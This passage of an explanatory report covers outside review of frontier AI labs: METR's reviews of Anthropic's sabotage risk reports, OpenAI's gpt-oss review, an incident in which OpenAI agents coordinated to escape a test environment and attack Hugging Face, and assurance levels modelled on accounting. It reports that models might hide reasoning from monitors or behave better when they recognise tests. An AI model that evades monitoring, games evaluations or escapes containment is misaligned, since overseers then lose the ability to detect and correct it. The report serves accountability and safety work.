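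METR began work on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data and answers to follow-up questions. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

The checklist exposed an error. Anthropic initially answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains. Anthropic revised parts of its report as a result. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn not to write them down, and anyone monitoring its reasoning could then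 miss a problem.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier ones. But METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

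### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR received the unredacted version on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. METR judged separately whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether its claims were right. The table gives the findings from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on four claims that Anthropic used throughout the report.

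| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agreed |
| Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agreed |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agreed |

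METR accepted that the tests had found nothing, but this is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden dangerous goals from them. METR suspected that the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. It also knew that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so they could have missed more. Anthropic had given a separate argument for why each of eight routes to catastrophe posed little risk, but METR found that three of those arguments relied on the same tests.

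METR also thought that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which an assessor could not have learned from the final count alone. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

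METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed no other AI company would use Claude widely with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Such use would give the model more opportunity for sabotage at that company.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence has some value because many users would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability. It is less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, as the Nimrod's long record showed, and a reviewer working before release wouldn't have it.

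Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Several of these concerned unclear or missing reasoning, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting. METR did not drop its objections about the survey and about the model recognising tests. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March, so readers can see what changed.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't. After Anthropic's confidentiality check, METR made only one change, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how the two latest Opus models differed. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to requesting redactions. The veto still matters when interpreting published reviews, because readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published.

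### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

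Anthropic had again used a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also noted that Anthropic had omitted the risk that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR was right to report both judgments. If it had reported only its agreement, Anthropic could have used the same weak method for its next model, when the answer might be different. Readers might have thought the model was dangerous if METR had said only that the evidence was inadequate.

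Anthropic planned to update the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. A correction after release can improve the next decision but not the original one.

### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, required outside review of a risk report only if the report was heavily redacted and covered a model past the threshold for automating AI research.

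The redaction condition makes some sense, since outsiders can criticise a report they can read. But some of METR's objections drew on private answers, so the public could not have found them all. The threshold condition is a bigger problem. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, and METR found the evidence behind such a judgment inadequate. A developer that underestimates its model could therefore avoid the review that would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, so METR's reviews of that model weren't compulsory.

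Version 3.2, in force from 29 April, partly fixed this. According to Anthropic, it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. The trust can now request a review even when Anthropic doesn't think one is needed, which is an improvement if the trust uses this power.

### The outside review for gpt-oss

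In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download. Users could remove the safety training, and OpenAI couldn't recall the models if it had made a mistake. It therefore estimated the worst case by further training the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. It concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High threshold.

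METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. According to OpenAI's model card, they saw a draft of the research paper and private details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data and created a new test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory instructions.

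OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them. The gpt-oss reviewers had a slightly different role, improving the tests while OpenAI could still change them. This was a sensible use of their limited time, since few organisations could have afforded to repeat the training. But the reviewers did not have to approve the release or check every result, so OpenAI could accurately say that outside experts reviewed its method, but not that they found the models safe.

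### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR led an investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026, after the harm had occurred. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what the agents had done and why. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones.

Investigators have an advantage after an event because they can study real behaviour instead of guessing how a model might act, and they know where to look. Even so, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that researchers lack good ways to understand many AI agents working together. More time on site would have helped but wouldn't have fully solved that problem.

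Understanding the agents is not enough to explain the incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists decisions that employees made about how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when models coordinated to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial fix.

An earlier procedural assessment could have checked who had made such decisions and whether staff had escalated earlier escapes. If OpenAI's rules required a supervisor or a complete fix before restarting, the assessor might have found a breach in the records. Without such a rule, a compliance review might have found nothing wrong, but an assessor looking at the design of the procedures could still have reported that the rule was missing.

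In a substantive assessment, outsiders could have tried to break out of the test environment, or placed a harmless decoy outside it to see whether agents would reach it. They could also have checked whether monitors raised an alarm and whether anyone responded. If the testers had broken out or an agent had reached the decoy, that would have challenged the assumption that the environment was secure, even if nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face. It is easy to exaggerate in hindsight what these tests would have found, because the testers might have tried the wrong model or missed the weakness.

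The timing of an assessment matters as much as its type. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluation, but it is right that an assessor who arrives shortly before release can't prevent an accident during training.

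### What OpenAI's four assessors will examine

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give outsiders access earlier in development. Apollo's part is the closest to a review of a whole argument. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it identifies four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

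- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out a tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while staff were using it internally.
- Somebody would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims depend on each other. If nobody can detect subversive reasoning, finding no attempts in the internal records is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo has a team of six to examine the claims and plans two public reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that both will include the questions it couldn't assess.

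METR can set its own priorities when searching for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful results), and can test versions of the model from different stages of the run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also calls for assessing whether a company's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A broader METR assessment of monitoring at OpenAI still depends on agreeing its scope.

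Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests could show that a good score means little because the tests leave out an important kind of behaviour. Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses, though the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four agreements covers OpenAI's governance. The planned second Transluce project would come closer because it would include information about how test results affect release decisions. For now, the assessors could find that an excellent test had produced a serious warning without learning whether anyone with authority acted on it.

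The agreements had produced no public findings by early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the disputed limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. If Apollo can't reach a conclusion, it should say so separately for each of the four claims, because it may have good evidence about training and almost none about internal use.

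### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when people draw conclusions about a whole company from an assessment of one part of it, or examine the wrong part for the risk in question. This can happen even when the original finding is correct. For example, a well-tested model can still cause harm if the company runs it without filters, and a company with excellent security for customers' data may have weak controls on its own AI agents.

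The November agreements could easily lead to this mistake. METR might find no serious misalignment in the training run it examined, and newspapers might then report that assessors had found OpenAI's models safe. But a smaller run with different rewards could still have produced a dangerous model. Favourable reports from all four assessors would not rule this out if none of them had examined that model.

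Conversely, a board with strong powers and experienced members may make a company look well run, but it doesn't show that the company's biology tests are any good.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues favour assessing the whole organisation, including its models, the systems around them, computing, security and decision-making. The objection is that nobody can examine all of this in depth, and a broad review might end up like the Nimrod safety case, covering everything with little serious work. It is better to list everything, then test a few parts thoroughly.

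At Larkfield, the assessor could make a grid with the company's eight models as rows and training, internal use, contractors and customers as columns. If the assessor tested only the filters on the latest model's customer product, 31 of the 32 boxes would be blank. Larkfield might have good reasons to leave some of them blank, such as having withdrawn a model, but it would have to give them before claiming that its overall risk was acceptable.

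## Setting the level of assurance and reporting the conclusion

An assessor may test one box of Larkfield's grid thoroughly, check ten others briefly and leave the rest blank, so readers need to know how much confidence to place in each finding. Accountants have standard levels of assurance and standard wording for this, and AI assessors can borrow most of both.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

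Accountants often check things other than past financial results, such as whether a company complied with a law. An international standard they use for this work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), has two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. To give limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still add meaningfully to readers' confidence.

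| Level | How the conclusion might read |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | "In our opinion, Larkfield complied, in all material respects, with its safety framework." |
| Limited | "Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Larkfield broke its safety framework." |

A limited-assurance conclusion means only that the accountant found no problem, so its value depends on how much the accountant checked. An accountant could write it after reading one approval form or 500. The report must therefore summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. It can also name tests that a fuller engagement would normally include.

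An accountant who notices a possible problem has to investigate until they can confirm it or rule it out. They can't ignore it and still write that nothing came to their attention. For example, if Larkfield's assessor saw that the testers had used plain prompts, the assessor would have to find out whether better prompts changed the result.

An assessor can realistically give reasonable assurance on many procedural questions, because it can examine all eight of Larkfield's releases. Reasonable assurance is much harder to give about a model's abilities, because an untried prompt might change the answer, so an assessor can usually honestly offer only limited assurance about them.

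Some engagements provide no assurance. If Larkfield hires an accountant only to count the signed approval forms and report the number, that is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, and readers have to draw their own conclusions.

### Unqualified, qualified and adverse conclusions

At either level, an accountant can reach a favourable conclusion, two kinds of unfavourable one, or none.

| Conclusion | When an accountant uses it | Example at Larkfield |
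|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (or "unmodified") | No material problem | All eight releases had approval on time |
| Qualified | A material problem with limited effects, introduced by "except for" | Approval for the fifth release came late |
| Adverse | A material problem with pervasive effects | Five releases had no approval |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence to reach any conclusion | Larkfield lost the logs that show when customers got access |

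Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the subject or cover a large share of it. An AI assessor shouldn't judge this by page count. Biology might take up two pages of Larkfield's 60-page risk report, but a false claim there could matter more than everything else. An assessor who found one should give a separate adverse conclusion on biology rather than list the claim as an exception in a generally favourable report.

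### When a developer refuses access

If Larkfield refuses to hand over its test logs, the assessor should first look for other evidence, perhaps by rerunning the test. If that fails, an accountant working under ISAE 3000 has to issue a qualified conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. Refused access doesn't justify an adverse conclusion by itself, because the accountant hasn't found anything wrong. But an accountant who has also found a material error must describe both the error and the missing evidence, so the company can't keep that error out of the report by refusing access.

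A disclaimer is usually better for the public than a withdrawal, since readers learn nothing from an assessor who leaves quietly.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This would discourage refusals, but a company with nothing to hide may still refuse for a poor reason. A modest version would work well, in which the assessor reports what the company refused and why, and gives it no credit for a safeguard that nobody could check.

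### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which draw on these accounting terms and, at the top level, on the verification of arms control treaties.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Private tests of dangerous abilities, some attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff |
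| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, decision records, staff in several teams | Repeating some of the developer's tests, thorough attacks on safeguards, comparing policy with practice |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their training data, any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen |
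| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of sites | Several independent teams, tests of the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers |

An API lets the assessor send prompts to a model and receive answers without seeing its internals. The next table shows what each level can achieve, with cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as loose and very uncertain.

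| Level | What the assessor can detect | What the assessor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
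| AAL-3 | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An assessor at AAL-1 would probably accept the backdated approval form for Larkfield's fifth release, because assessors at this level mostly take a company's account at face value. An assessor at AAL-2 could compare the form with system records, but might still miss a contractor's server outside the sample.

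METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly like AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and updated its answers to a questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. Suppose one assessor spends three weeks on Larkfield's model at AAL-1 and finds no dangerous ability. Another spends six months at AAL-2 and finds that the model succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts at the biology tasks. The second report has a higher level of assurance, but its finding is more worrying. Larkfield therefore shouldn't advertise that it "achieved AAL-2", because the level doesn't show that the model is safe.

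### Progress towards AAL-2

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-2 would be achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. By early December, no assessor appeared to have published an assessment that clearly met AAL-2.

The nearest published work may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. In the spirit of AAL-2, METR looked beyond individual models to the companies themselves, but it covered only one type of risk over four weeks.

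Protecting secrets has become easier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model inside secure hardware that hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. One of the partners was AVERI, an institute that Brundage leads. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the security added less than 5% to the computing, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review.

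However, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family, and nobody published a safety score. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified part of the evidence that the hardware was secure. AVERI doesn't intend to do this work routinely either. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans to conduct pilot audits.

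OpenAI's four assessors may get closer to AAL-2 if they receive the access that OpenAI promised, but they have yet to report.

The forecast was about what would be feasible, so the lack of a finished audit doesn't prove it wrong. Most of the parts of such an audit exist separately, but no developer seems willing to give one assessor all of them for long enough. The White House accord adds little pressure to do so because, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, it sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

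### Three conclusions about Larkfield

Suppose an assessor checks the records for Larkfield's eighth release and finds them in order. A procedural conclusion at reasonable assurance could read:

> In our opinion, Larkfield complied, in all material respects, with three commitments in its safety framework when it released its eighth model. Staff ran the biology evaluation on the released version, the result was below 20%, and the named officer approved the release before customers got access. We did not assess whether the evaluation could detect a dangerous model.

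A newspaper might report this as "Larkfield passes independent safety audit". Someone who read only the headline or the first sentence could make several mistakes that illustrate the expectation gap.

| What a hurried reader might infer | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| The model can't help anyone make a biological weapon | The assessor checked only that the test took place and what result staff recorded |
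| Outside experts consider 20% a safe threshold | The assessor took the threshold from Larkfield's framework |
| Larkfield's filters work | The assessor didn't test them |
| Larkfield keeps its promises | The assessor checked three promises for one release |

Desai warns of the same confusion when major risks fall outside an assessor's scope. The last sentence of the conclusion helps only if people quote it. Putting it in the same paragraph as the favourable finding makes it harder to leave out.

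Now suppose a second assessor repeats the evaluation with better prompts and tools, and the model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. A substantive conclusion at limited assurance could read:

> Larkfield states that its eighth model succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts at its biology tasks. Based on three weeks of testing, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this statement is wrong. We made 100 attempts with better prompts and search tools, and the model succeeded in ten. We did not train the model further, which a skilled attacker might do. This assessment gives substantially less assurance than a fuller one would.

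If the model had succeeded in 25 attempts, the second assessor would have had to reach an adverse conclusion, but the conclusion on procedures would have stayed the same.

A combined report could cover both subjects, with a qualified conclusion on substance:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "We examined the release of Larkfield's eighth model, its biology abilities and its filters. We did not examine cybersecurity, training or use by Larkfield's own staff." |
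| Procedure (reasonable assurance) | "In our opinion, Larkfield complied, in all material respects, with its three commitments for this release." |
| Substance (limited assurance, qualified) | "Except for the possible effects of the gap below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to doubt Larkfield's statement that the model is below the 20% threshold and that its filters work wherever the model runs." |
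| Reason for the qualification | "Larkfield did not let us test the filters on its contractors' system, citing a confidentiality agreement. We do not know whether they work there." |
| Other finding | "Larkfield's own 20 attempts were too few to support its statement about the threshold. We relied on our 100." |
| Redactions | "Larkfield asked us to remove two biology tasks. They do not change our conclusions." |
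| Expiry | "Our conclusion on substance expires when Larkfield changes the model, its tools or its filters, and after six months at the latest." |

A qualified conclusion is suitable here only if contractors account for a small part of the model's use. If most requests went through them, the assessor should disclaim a conclusion on the filters.

A report should state its scope as prominently as its conclusion. MINT Research notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed a scope with OpenAI that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. A reader who missed that exclusion might assume the investigators had examined the training and found nothing important.

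Under ISAE 3000, a report that mentions an expert, such as a biologist who judged the tasks, can't imply that the expert's involvement reduces the lead assessor's responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB has amended the standard in connection with new ethics rules on outside experts, and the amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

Assessors shouldn't copy these examples too closely. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) raises the concern that model reports might encourage boilerplate. The Larkfield report is useful because it gives the number of attempts, the missing system and the reason for the refusal, and these details will differ every time.

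### Disclosing redactions

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a redacted version or a summary, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

METR made a similar confirmation at the start of its Frontier Risk Report, stating that, except where the report indicated otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is good practice because readers can't judge missing text for themselves.

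METR also acknowledged the statement's limits. Deciding what was important required subjective judgment, and METR removed several interesting details that supported its main claims without qualifying the statement. It let companies leave the pilot silently before they approved the use of their private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

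The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* argues that assessors should record the reasons for redactions and whether there was any material disagreement. Larkfield's assessor could do this in a short list, with entries such as "half a page, biology task, could help an attacker". If the removed text would lead a reader to a different conclusion, the assessor should also change the public conclusion.

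### Why procedure and substance need separate results

Suppose Larkfield scores 100 for procedure and 20 for substance, while a competitor scores 20 and 100. Both average 60. Larkfield has perfect records of tests that could miss a dangerous model, whereas the competitor tests its models well but forgets to get signatures. The companies need different remedies, and their customers face different risks.

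Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because Larkfield could still make up for a weak biology evaluation with better paperwork. An average would also mix a conclusion at reasonable assurance with one at limited assurance, so readers couldn't tell how much confidence to place in the combined score.

Broad ratings can hide important differences. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but OpenAI led on risk assessment. The risk assessment grade would have been more useful to a reader who cared mainly about how companies test their models.

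Buyers and regulators may reasonably want a simple answer, and they can get one by setting a minimum for each part. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the assessor had given an unqualified conclusion on procedure and had found no serious weakness in the evaluations. Larkfield's perfect records would not help it meet the second condition.

### When a conclusion expires

An accountant working under ISAE 3000 must consider events up to the date of the report and respond appropriately to important facts that emerge later, but need not keep checking for them. That is not enough for AI models, which can change the day after the assessor signs. Changes also affect the two kinds of conclusion differently.

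| Change | Procedural conclusion | Substantive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield trains the model further | Still true of the original release | Expires until somebody repeats the tests |
| Customers get a new search tool | Still true of the original release | Expires for abilities that the tool could improve |
| Staff switch off a filter for some users | Still true of the original release, though Larkfield may now be breaking its framework | Expires for those users |
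| A new officer takes over approvals | Still true of past releases, but a weaker guide to future ones | Unaffected |
| Researchers publish a better elicitation method | Still true of the original release | Needs review, although Larkfield has changed nothing |

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor fast changes such as new settings. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be before an assessor has to look again. Larkfield and its assessor should therefore specify in their contract which changes trigger a new review, and require Larkfield to tell the assessor about changes in advance.

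A separate AAL-1 assessment for each of Larkfield's eight releases a year would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million at the estimated prices, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a year of continuous assessment at the top two levels to cost. A standing team that reran the most important tests after each release would probably be cheaper than a new full assessment each time.

The assessor could also maintain a public page that lists the model version each conclusion covers and marks the conclusion as expired when the version changes. Otherwise, Larkfield's sales staff could keep showing customers a favourable report about a model the company had already replaced.
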